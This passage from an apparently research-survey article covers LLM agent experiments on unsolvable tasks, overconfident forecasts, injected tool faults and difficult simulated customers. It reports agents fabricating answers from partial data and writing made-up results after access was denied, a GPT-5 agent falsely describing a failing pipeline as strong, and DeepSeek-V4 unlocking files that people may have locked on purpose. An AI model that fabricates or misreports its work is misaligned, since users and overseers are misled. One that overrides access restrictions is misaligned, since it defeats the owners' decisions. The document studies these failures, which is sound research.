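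This is weak evidence for memorization, though memorization is plausible. FeasiGen had removed the required tools, so we would expect the models not to call them. The table's counts of "correct" completions also match the false continues exactly, for every model on every benchmark. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, GPT-5.5 has 106 "correct" completions out of 445 tasks, or 23.8%, which is also its false continue rate. Taken literally, the table would mean that every model that went ahead got the right answer every time. More likely, it repeats the false continue counts, with no check of the answers.

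Some of the 91 answers may be memorized, and others may come from general knowledge or be *fabrications*, meaning specific answers stated as fact that are wrong or unsupported by what the tools returned. Changing the names and numbers in each task would help separate the memorized answers from the rest, because a memorized answer would then be wrong. The distinction matters to users because an invented flight time misleads them, whereas a correct answer recalled from memory only breaks an instruction.

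### Missing facts are harder to notice than stated obstacles

The *Agent Planning Benchmark* includes 400 unsolvable tasks, which Sun and colleagues made by spoiling each of 100 solvable ones in four ways:

- **Contradiction.** They added a condition that the agent can't meet. One task requires a particular service to verify every change, then mentions that the service is down.
- **Missing information.** The request depends on something the agent has no way of knowing, such as a phrase "that I mentioned in our phone call earlier".
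- **Missing tools.** They removed the tools for an essential action and ruled out doing it any other way. One agent has to find a pizza place on a map website but can't click.
- **Missing image.** The request refers to a picture that the agent never receives.

An LLM judge then checked whether the model had explicitly refused. The table gives the refusal rates of five of the 12 models:

| Model | Contradiction | Missing information | Missing tools | Missing image |
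|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72% | 11% | 7% | 64% |

All 12 models refused contradictory tasks more often than tasks with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and the open models also refused tasks with missing tools much less often than contradictory ones, but GPT-5 and the Gemini models refused both about equally often. A 2025 model can therefore notice that a tool is missing, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 went ahead in 84% of such cases.

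The label "contradiction" is loose, since these tasks often tell the agent outright that a service it needs is down. A model can catch the problem just by taking the request literally. Missing information is harder to notice. If a step depends on what was said on the phone, the model has to work out that it needs those words and that nothing provides them. Models had the same difficulty with unstated conditions in *SIMMER*'s kitchen tasks. Refusal is also a strict standard for missing information, since a good assistant would just ask for the phrase.

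Gemini 3 Pro noticed missing tools in 65% of cases but a missing image in only 16%, so a model's score on one kind of missing resource poorly predicts how it will handle another.

### Forecasts before a coding task

An agent may also go ahead because it overrates its chances. In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks in a single attempt. They then had the models attempt the tasks in separate conversations. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, even though the prompt warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

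An overconfident forecaster can still be useful. If a model predicts a 90% chance of success on every task it will solve and 80% on every task it will fail, its forecasts are too high on average but rank the tasks correctly. Researchers measure this ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Most of the models scored above 0.5, so their forecasts gave some information about which tasks were too hard.

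### What the models learned from failing

In the second experiment, a model received offers for nine Python tasks, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for an incorrect one. After each task it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could see the whole history throughout.

Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models could solve and 193 that none could. They used every possible pattern of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, 2⁹ = 512 in all, so that each contract had an even chance of being solvable. If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

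½*a* − ½*b*.

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and neither does declining everything. A perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract.

Some models changed considerably with experience. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began by accepting most contracts, but by the fifth it accepted only about half, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The models that improved did so mostly by turning down more work, as their ability to tell solvable from unsolvable tasks increased only slightly.

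All the models remained overconfident, even though the prompt had told them that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. At the ninth contract, their average estimate of their chance of success was still above 50%.

Were the models ignoring their own forecasts? Barkan and colleagues looked for the forecast *p* at which each model switched from declining to accepting. For a model with *w* dollars, that point should satisfy

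*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *u*(*w*) is the value it places on having *w* dollars. If each dollar is worth the same, the solution is *p* = 0.5. The models kept to a threshold quite consistently, and theirs were higher than that, which means they were averse to risk. Their decisions made sense given their forecasts, and they lost money because the forecasts were too high. This also explains how Claude Sonnet 3.5 could decline many more contracts after lowering its forecasts only a little: many of them had been just above its threshold.

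These two experiments ran with reasoning switched off, because a model that can think at length might solve the task before giving its forecast. The third experiment used longer tasks and included reasoning models. Agents had up to 70 tool calls to fix a bug in an existing program, and after each call they estimated their chance of success. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about the bug. The reasoning models forecast no better than the others.

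### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, repeated the question with newer models and harder bugs. Each of three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A second agent, running on the same model, then estimated the first one's chance of success. It made separate estimates with different information:

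- Before the work, it could read the task and the program's files but couldn't run or change anything.
- During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.
- After the work, it saw the proposed fix and could explore the changed program.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
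| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Before the work, the agents' forecasts of success were too high by 35, 77 and 37 percentage points. An agent this overconfident has little reason to include a fallback in its plan. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between hard and easy tasks.

Forecasts made after seeing the finished fix were still too high, by 39, 55 and 34 points. They also separated successes from failures slightly less well than the forecasts made before the work. For Claude Opus 4.5, AUROC was 0.55 after the work and 0.64 before it. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, although all three models showed the same pattern. Asking the second agent to look for bugs before forecasting lowered its forecasts, but they were still too high.

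The confidence estimates fell during the work, and at the 75% mark Claude Opus 4.5 was too pessimistic. But they fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones, so a drop in confidence was not a useful warning of failure.

Barkan and colleagues found that Claude models grew more confident during the work, while here confidence fell. Several differences between the studies could explain this. In the earlier study, the agent judged its own progress on easier bugs. In the later one, a second agent judged the first agent's unfinished work, with a prompt that told it to look for signs of confusion. How confidence changes during a run apparently depends heavily on which agent is asked and how.

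### How much more the task will cost

A plan can also assume that the agent has enough time or money to finish. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *BAGEN* with five models in four settings: box-pushing puzzles, questions that need several searches, software bugs, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. They first recorded each agent's run without a limit. Then they showed the same model the record up to each turn and asked how much more the task would require. The model could give a range or declare that finishing within the budget was impossible.

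In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the true figure fell above the range more often than below it. The weaker models were more optimistic.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, models erred in the opposite direction, but they were asked about time, so they could use figures for how long people take, whereas they have no human figures to use for tokens.

Warnings also came late. In runs that eventually failed, models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of those judgments may have been reasonable, since a run that eventually fails can look promising halfway through. But on the search questions, three of the five models never correctly identified a failing run.

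Lin and colleagues then tried ending each run the first time the model output "impossible". This saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings look large given how late the warnings come. This is probably partly because the rule acts on the first "impossible", even if the model would have reversed that answer a turn later.

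### Optimism about the environment or about oneself

An agent's chance of success depends on two things. Let *E* mean that everything outside the agent's control is as the plan requires. If the plan fails whenever *E* is false, then

P(success) = P(*E*) × P(success | *E*).

An agent's forecast of success can be too high because the agent overrates the environment or because it overrates its own ability. Only the first error is an assumption that the environment is cooperative.

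The Python tasks come close to isolating the second factor. Each was self-contained, and no tool or other person could interfere, yet every model was overconfident. FeasiGen does the reverse by setting P(*E*) to zero, so a model that goes ahead has misjudged what its remaining tools can do. The bug-fixing tasks lie between the two, because the tools work but a fix may depend on facts about the software that the agent hasn't checked. *BAGEN* also mixes the two factors, since the tokens an agent will need depend largely on its own behavior, while the warehouse's costs also depend on its surroundings.

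High forecasts on coding tasks are therefore poor evidence that agents expect tools and people to cooperate. A better test would compare an agent's forecasts for the same task with all the tools present and with an essential tool removed. If the forecast hardly changed, the agent would be ignoring its environment. The rates may also have changed, since the newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the first half of 2026.

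In practice the two errors can occur together. One task in the study by Kaddour and colleagues was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success and named a precondition as the main risk: the fix needed the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath the browser, and the agent had no reference to look it up in. After seeing a tidy-looking fix, the forecasting agent raised its estimate to 82%, but the fix failed.

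Longer projects leave more room for such mistakes. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents up to a day to improve on published machine-learning methods. One GPT-5 agent was supposed to train a simulated robot on artificial experience, but its code for generating that experience had never produced any. The agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, while a method supplied with the task scored 3,395. It made such claims after changing the code or starting a job, without first comparing its results with the supplied method.

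Another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, left a training program running and checked its log at least six times over eight hours. The log had stopped growing at 12:57 p.m. The agent noticed this but decided that the program was probably buffering its output, and kept waiting, when in fact the program had crashed. The mistake was entirely about the environment, and the agent had already seen the evidence against its assumption.

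## Experiments in which tools fail or access is denied

The training program's crash at 12:57 p.m. is a single case. To learn how often agents miss such failures, researchers cause them on purpose, a technique called *fault injection*. A small program sits between the agent and its tools and passes most calls through unchanged. At a chosen point, it returns an error or altered data instead of the real result, which the agent never sees.

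When the agent arranging the review meeting tries to book a room, the injector could return "503 Service Unavailable" once and then let the booking through, or return "403 Forbidden" every time. Both are *visible faults* because the agent gets an error message, but only the 503 clears on a retry. For a silent fault, the injector could cut off the calendar at fifty entries with no error message.

A fair test also needs a run without the fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) recorded every tool response from a normal run, then replayed the task from those records with one response changed. If the agent behaves differently in the replay, the changed response is the likely cause.

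In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) chose which faults to inject based on bug reports. They gathered 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An LLM sorted the threads, and 13,824 described a failure that the researchers could reproduce. About 71% of these failures were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed output, and 10% were delays or missing responses. About 91% of the failures were persistent.

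Those shares probably differ from what agents encounter in practice, because people rarely report a timeout that clears by itself and can't report a wrong value they didn't notice.

### ToolMaze

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models on ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks with simulated tools for travel, shopping, finance and office work. The tasks have four structures, with 100 tasks of each:

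- **Linear.** The agent has to call about five tools in a row, and none has a substitute.
- **Substitute.** One step has an alternative, which may be a single tool or a short series of tools.
- **Detour.** Two different series of tools can do the same part of the job.
- **Several branches.** The task averages 11 calls and combines substitutes and detours.

Each task ran once without a fault and once with each of four faults, which were either visible or silent and either transient or persistent. A transient fault affected only the first call to a tool, while a persistent one affected every call. Where a step had alternatives, the injector broke whichever one the agent tried first and left the others working, so no agent could avoid the fault by luck.

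ToolMaze's visible transient faults were messages such as "Gateway Timeout" and "Too Many Requests". The persistent ones included missing tools, expired licenses, suspended accounts and forbidden access. For the silent faults, an LLM wrote corrupted results that a reader could catch by common sense, such as a negative price, a count of ten items above a list of two, or a record updated before its creation date. These are much easier to catch than a calendar that stops at fifty entries would be.

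The criterion for success depends on the fault. The agent should retry after a transient fault and work around a persistent one. On a linear task, the agent cannot work around a persistent fault, so it succeeds by stopping and reporting the problem.

The table shows success rates for five of the models. In each fault column, the arrow goes from the rate with the standard prompt to the rate with a prompt that warned of possible failures.

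| Model | No fault | Visible, transient | Visible, persistent | Silent, transient | Silent, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49 → 75.5% | 27 → 39.5% | 5.75 → 27.75% | 6 → 25.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75 → 65.25% | 30 → 42.5% | 6.75 → 43.25% | 9 → 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75% | 68 → 71.25% | 34.75 → 46.75% | 12 → 25.5% | 9.75 → 19.75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 60 → 66.25% | 32.5 → 37% | 8 → 14.75% | 8.5 → 17% |
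| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 42.25 → 48.75% | 18.75 → 24% | 3.25 → 9.5% | 2.25 → 6% |

The other four models were GPT-5.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and two smaller Qwen models. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 70% of tasks when there was no fault. When there was a fault, its success rate averaged 31% across the four kinds, or 44% if it was warned.

With the standard prompt, a single temporary error cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's success from 77% to 49%, although one retry would have cleared the error. On linear tasks, its success fell from 87% to 36%. With the same errors, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success fell by less than two percentage points and Qwen3.5-397B's did not fall, so models of this generation are capable of retrying.

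Persistent faults reduced success more, and the size of the effect depended on the workaround available. With the standard prompt, Claude succeeded on 55% of tasks where one step had a substitute, 23% of tasks that needed a detour, and 6% of linear tasks, where it had to stop.

Models did worst when faults were silent. When a silent fault was transient, calling the tool again would have returned correct data, but none of the five models in the table succeeded on more than 12% of these tasks without a warning.

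An agent can notice a fault and still fail the task. In one linear task, a date-conversion tool kept returning corrupted data. One of the models recognized the corruption and called the next tool anyway.

### What the warning changed

With the warning, Claude's success under visible transient faults rose to 75.5%, about what it achieved without any fault. Its success under silent persistent faults improved greatly, from 6% to 25.25%, but it still failed about three times out of four.

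However, the prompt outlined recovery strategies as well as mentioning that tools may fail. It suggested that other combinations of tools might work, and it instructed the agent to check whether returned data were coherent and to stop and name the failed step if nothing could accomplish it. Its sample failure message mentioned a retry. An agent might therefore improve because it now expects faults or because it now knows how to handle them.

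The instruction to stop matters most on linear tasks with persistent faults, where stopping is the only way to succeed. When those faults were silent, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 5% to 54% on linear tasks, which accounts for about half of its overall gain under silent persistent faults. Claude's gain came mainly from tasks with a substitute, where it rose from 7% to 48%, so it was doing more than following the instruction to stop.

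Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, since each model's scores on two runs of the fault-free tasks differed by up to 3.5 points. Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only on tasks with a fault, so the results do not show how often a warned agent would reject good data or abandon a task it could have finished.

### The same error in a different place

The position of an error message affects whether an agent retries. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In their first experiment, when a temporary error appeared in the tool's reply, as it usually does, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, while the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, almost always repeated it.

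The researchers then removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note attached to the user's request. The note contained the same error text and no advice, but the five models now nearly always responded correctly to temporary errors. Ignorance of the error therefore can't explain the earlier results.

Without advice, however, two models became less likely to stop after an error that retrying could not fix. Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool even when the note ended with "Do not call any tool again." The model stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the message came in a new turn after the failed call.

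Woo and colleagues built an automatic version that keeps the failed call and adds a new turn with a note on whether to retry, correct the call or stop. On ToolMaze it raised success under visible faults by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, a set of 24 longer conversations.

A prompt that encourages retries can also do harm. Retrying is safe for reading a calendar, but not necessarily for sending money or invitations. If a payment tool times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a second call would then pay twice. The agent should first check whether the payment exists.

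### Whether larger models recover better

Zhu and colleagues plotted results against model size for the six open-weight models. For every tenfold increase in size, the success rate without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points, while the share of faults from which the agent recovered rose by 4.88 points. They conclude that the ability to recover improves 3.66 times more slowly with size than the ability to do the task.

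Six models are too few to support that figure, especially since they come from four developers and differ in much more than size. Three are Qwen models, and size made almost no difference among them even without faults: the version with 397 billion parameters succeeded on 42% of tasks and the one with 35 billion on 41.5%. The upward slope therefore depends heavily on differences between developers.

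Iannillo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with two models from one family, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. They ran each model on 25 tasks in three agent frameworks (the software that runs the loop of model and tools) under three conditions: no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector that drew its faults from the mix in the bug reports. They repeated each combination three times, for 1,350 runs in all.

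Faults cut the average task-completion score, as graded by an LLM judge, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. But the two models performed about equally well without faults, and the uncertainty was wide enough that either could have a moderate advantage. The experiment doesn't support the idea that larger models are more resilient to faults, but it doesn't rule it out.

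Depending on the model and framework, between 88% and 97% of runs with faults ended without a crash or a timeout. But among tasks that finished both with and without faults, faults lowered the score by 57%. Someone who monitored only whether the agent finished would have missed most of the loss in performance.

One agent appeared immune to tool faults because it never used its tools. Asked to convert units, it worked out every answer from memory, so no fault could affect that run. The judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its choice of tools. Of the 450 runs with the fault mix switched on, 55 encountered no faults, and excluding them raises the average drop in score from 60% to 67%.

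### RetryRealistic

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) keeps separate counts of two outcomes that a low success rate can hide. An agent that can't read a sales file might say so, which leaves the user with a problem, or it might report an invented total, which leaves the user with a false belief.

The RetryRealistic test environment uses real software, whereas ToolMaze uses simulated tools. The agent works in an actual file system whose operating system enforces permissions, and it can query databases, run a restricted set of commands and contact a local web server. There are 30 tasks, and the minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven depending on the task. Every task has a known answer and a planned way around the fault.

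The researchers used nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on a retry half the time. Missing files, denied permissions, required logins, failed commands, malformed output and partial results did not clear. Four agents produced 2,100 runs with faults, and an LLM judge sorted each final answer into one of three groups:

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
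|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so accuracy was a poor predictor of what an agent did when it failed.

The label "honest failure" is generous because it includes runs that produced no answer, so an agent that ran out of steps counts as honest even if it never recognized the problem. Kaynar and colleagues also ran the tasks without faults but don't report scores for those runs, so some of the errors, especially the smaller Llama model's, may not have been caused by the faults.

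### Partial data and denied permission

Outcomes differed greatly by type of fault. The next table combines the results for all four agents and shows six of the nine fault types.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
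| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. The addition was right and every number came from a tool, but the agent had assumed it had the whole file.

The true rate of fabrication with partial data is probably above 38.3%, because the fault took effect in only 223 of the 324 runs assigned to it. In the others, the agent never made the targeted call, or the call returned something the injector couldn't shorten, such as a single row. If all the fabrications came from the 223 runs, the rate among them would be about 56%.

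When denied permission, agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs. They fabricated about as often as after a timeout, and the denial mainly replaced correct answers with honest failures. Partial data was the outlier, with agents fabricating more than twice as often as after any other fault.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. In their analysis, fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%. These figures support their conclusion, but most of the variation had other causes, such as differences between tasks.

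### Changing only what the tool returned

Different faults hit different tools in different tasks, so the comparison above can't prove that the returned data caused the fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 27 tasks. They kept the task, the affected call and the persistence of the fault fixed, and changed only what came back:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
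|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This is strong evidence that plausible but incomplete data cause fabrication. The share of honest failures hardly changed, so many runs that would have ended in a fabrication ended in a correct answer when the tool returned a clear error message. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the error message. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with the error message, so the message helped it little.

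To see whether agents suspected a problem, Kaynar and colleagues checked how often they repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs (91%), the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The researchers call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad data on first contact and bases its answer on it.

The low number of repeats is weaker evidence for that explanation than the experiment with changed content, because an agent that distrusted a result might still not repeat the call. These faults were persistent, so repeating the call would have returned bad data again. An agent that noticed the problem would have done better to use another tool, and some probably did, since more than half the runs with malformed output ended in a correct answer.

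AgentCheck's results are similar and cover a wider range of silent faults. Mazumder and Lia ran five setups of four models on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. For each kind of tool error, such as a timeout or denied access, the agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 of the ten scenarios. They passed about half as many when the data were out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or missing without explanation.

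In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion. Three of the five setups presented this figure as current, even though the tool's response included the year. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, gave a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves, and they treat the result as a hypothesis to test elsewhere.

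### Finding another way

After noticing a persistent fault, an agent still has to find an alternative. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this step with 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions. Each question had at least two solutions, one using a single function and the other combining several. When the agent called a function from one solution, the environment could disable it and reply that it was unavailable and the agent should try another. The other solution still worked.

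GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 38.4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 71.4% to 41.1%. The three open models, two versions of Llama and one of Qwen, lost between 39% and 45% of their original accuracy.

These agents received messages that something had failed. Their main difficulty was searching the library. In 53% to 66% of failed runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen 2.5 instead received only the three functions it needed, disabling one barely reduced its accuracy. A larger library made the alternatives harder to find, even when an agent searched for them.

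In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun and colleagues left models with almost no need to search for an alternative tool. In 300 cases, they gave a model the history of a task in which an important tool had just failed, added a working substitute to the list of tools, and asked for the next action. Gemini 3 Pro chose the substitute in 78% of cases and GPT-5 in 76.3%. GPT-4o chose it in only 42.3%, and more often used some other tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash retried the broken tool in 24.3% of cases. None of the 12 models refused to continue in more than 2% of cases.

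Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The newest models in any of the fault studies, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from the first half of 2026. Current agents may do better.

### What a failed recovery says about the plan

To recover from a fault, an agent has to notice it, choose a suitable response and carry that response out. Its chance of recovery is therefore

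P(recover) = P(notice) × P(suitable response | notice) × P(carry it out | suitable response).

A recovery rate alone can't distinguish agents that fail for different reasons. An agent that notices 90% of faults, chooses well in 80% of those cases and carries out 70% of those choices recovers about half the time. So does an agent that notices only half of all faults but handles those perfectly. The first mostly has trouble finding or following another route, while the second trusts its tools too much.

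The experiments include examples of both. In RetryRealistic, the agent that added up half a sales file apparently never suspected that rows were missing. In *Hell or High Water*, the agents received an explicit message and still failed, mostly because they couldn't find the other functions. Woo and colleagues' models often failed to repeat a call until the same error appeared in another part of the conversation. That has more to do with how a model reads a conversation than with what its plan assumed.

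Successful recovery is also weak evidence that the agent planned for failure. FF-Replan, for example, won a planning competition without preparing for any failure. An LLM agent that retries after a timeout may likewise have had no contingency plan before the error occurred.

The agent's actions before anything fails, such as comparing the number of calendar entries with the total, would be better evidence about the plan. ToolMaze and RetryRealistic score how the agent recovers and what it finally delivers, but they don't score such precautions separately. Their results on silent faults come closest to measuring a hidden assumption, because the agent can succeed only if it questions a result that looks normal.

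### When the fault is a refusal

A denied permission differs from other faults because the tool may be working as its owner intended. ToolMaze counts denied permissions among its persistent faults but reports them together with missing and discontinued tools, so its scores can't show how agents respond to denials alone.

Woo and colleagues tested access refusals in isolation with Qwen Code, a coding agent. The agent had to fetch data from a service, write a results file and check the file with tests. On six tasks, the service refused access because the agent lacked a required token. Running on Qwen3-32B, the agent made an average of 3.8 requests to the service. It reported the problem in half of the runs and wrote a results file with made-up data in the other half. With Qwen3-8B, it made an average of 7.7 requests and made up results in a third of the runs.

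When the researchers turned on their automatic note saying that a retry wouldn't help and that the agent should inform the user, the agent made one request and reported the refusal in all 12 runs. The sample is small, but the agent could evidently handle a refusal properly once it knew what kind of error it faced.

In *AgentCheck*, a simple program that repeated failed calls raised Llama 3.3's score on refusals from 3 to 10 out of 10. Apparently the injected refusal blocked only one call and the next one went through, so the scenario resembled a temporary error more than a real denial of access.

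In RetryRealistic, the refusals were real and lasting because the file itself was locked. Switching to another tool usually didn't help, and only 6.6% of runs ended in a correct answer. The test environment also stopped the agents from changing the file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues removed that restriction on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4 often unlocked the file, and its share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's share rose only from zero to 4.2%.

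RetryRealistic counts getting around a locked file as successful recovery, which is reasonable if somebody locked the file by mistake. But people also lock files to keep others out, and an agent that assumes every lock is a malfunction will override their decision. RetryRealistic doesn't include a file owner whom the agent could ask.

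## Experiments with users, rivals and people whose permission is needed

Unlike a locked file, which blocks every request in the same way, a person may react differently depending on what an agent does. The person can also misunderstand the agent, waste its time, bargain with it or lie to it. Researchers usually have another language model play the person, so their results depend on how convincingly that model imitates someone difficult.

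### Difficult users who still want the task done

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, tested agents on simulated customers with four bad habits:

- asking for services that no tool provides, such as a window seat when the train-booking tool has no seat option
- digressing into chat about personal interests, and complaining if the agent ignores it
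- losing patience after a failure or delay, and insulting, threatening or hurrying the agent
- sending incomplete messages, such as "Book train, 2" or "I want to res"

The agents worked on 157 of the shop and airline tasks from τ-bench and 89 tasks from MultiWOZ, in which a customer books some combination of restaurants, rooms, trains and taxis. Five models attempted each task four times with a cooperative customer and four times with each kind of difficult one. An attempt succeeded only if it left the database in exactly the right state.

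A difficult customer might forget to mention the travel date, which would make the task impossible and the comparison unfair. The researchers split each customer's goal into small pieces of information, and a program tracked which ones the customer had mentioned. If the customer tried to end the conversation early, the program added the missing pieces to the last message. Another check kept the customer from ending the conversation before the agent had acted. Afterward, a language model reviewed each conversation, and the researchers reran any that had left something out. In a sample of 1,230 conversations, 37 failed this review, and about half of those were false alarms, such as when the reviewer didn't recognize "Wi-Fi" as "internet".

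The table shows success rates for the two strongest models. The last column gives the average share of its cooperative success rate that a model lost, across all five models and both sets of tasks. The figure for digression is from the study, and the others are calculated from its results in the same way.

| Customer | GPT-4.1 mini, MultiWOZ | Qwen3-235B, MultiWOZ | GPT-4.1 mini, τ-bench | Qwen3-235B, τ-bench | Average loss |
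|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 92.7% | 77.8% | 45.5% | 41.4% | – |
| Unavailable services | 89.3% | 62.4% | 41.7% | 36.8% | 12% |
| Digression | 89.3% | 57.3% | 39.5% | 32.3% | 29% |
| Impatience | 90.7% | 69.4% | 45.1% | 37.6% | 11% |
| Incomplete messages | 88.2% | 69.9% | 45.4% | 39.3% | 18% |

Weak models account for much of the average losses. GPT-4.1 nano's success rate on MultiWOZ, for example, fell from 23.6% to 9.8% when the customer digressed. No single habit lowered GPT-4.1 mini's success rate there by much, but combinations did, and it fell to 76.1% with a customer who both digressed and sent incomplete messages. All five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the sizes of these losses are weak evidence about current agents.

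### What the agents did wrong

When customers asked for unavailable services, most models repeatedly fetched tool documentation they had already read, apparently to find a way to fulfil the request. Qwen3-235B instead invented results for calls it had never made, 1.13 times per MultiWOZ conversation, compared with 0.33 times with cooperative customers. The rate rose almost as much, to 1.01, when customers merely digressed, so the inventions probably had a more general cause than an assumption that whatever a customer asks for must be possible.

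Agents more often failed to make a required booking at all when customers digressed. The digressions also left them fewer steps for the task, because each conversation was limited to 30. Shim and colleagues raised the limit to 50 for the two weakest models. Qwen3-30B's success rate with digressing customers rose from 27.2% to 34.6%, still well below the 47.8% it achieved with cooperative customers, so the limit explains only part of the loss.

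Incomplete messages hurt agents' performance most on MultiWOZ, where an agent has to look up how each tool works. Agents more often skipped the lookup and guessed, calling tools with settings that don't exist. In τ-bench, the prompt already includes the instructions for every tool, and agents almost never made such guesses.

The agents apologized much more to impatient customers. Shim and colleagues suggest that apologizing used up steps and provoked more anger, but their figures don't fit this idea well. GPT-4.1 nano apologized in 36% of its messages to impatient MultiWOZ customers, more than any other model, yet it succeeded slightly more often with them than with cooperative ones.

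These customers are difficult only in manner. They always supply the facts, stay until the agent has acted, and share its goal of a successful booking. The losses therefore measure how easily ordinary difficulties in conversation disrupt an agent. An agent that forgets the train while chatting about restaurants hasn't necessarily misjudged the customer.

### Why simulated users are too helpful

In most agent tests, a language model plays a customer with a goal and continues the conversation until the agent has met it. These simulated users tend to cooperate too much, which *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) calls *benevolence bias*. Language models tend to give likely replies, and the likely reply to "Could you give me your order number?" is the order number. Real customers sometimes answer a different question or change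 their minds.

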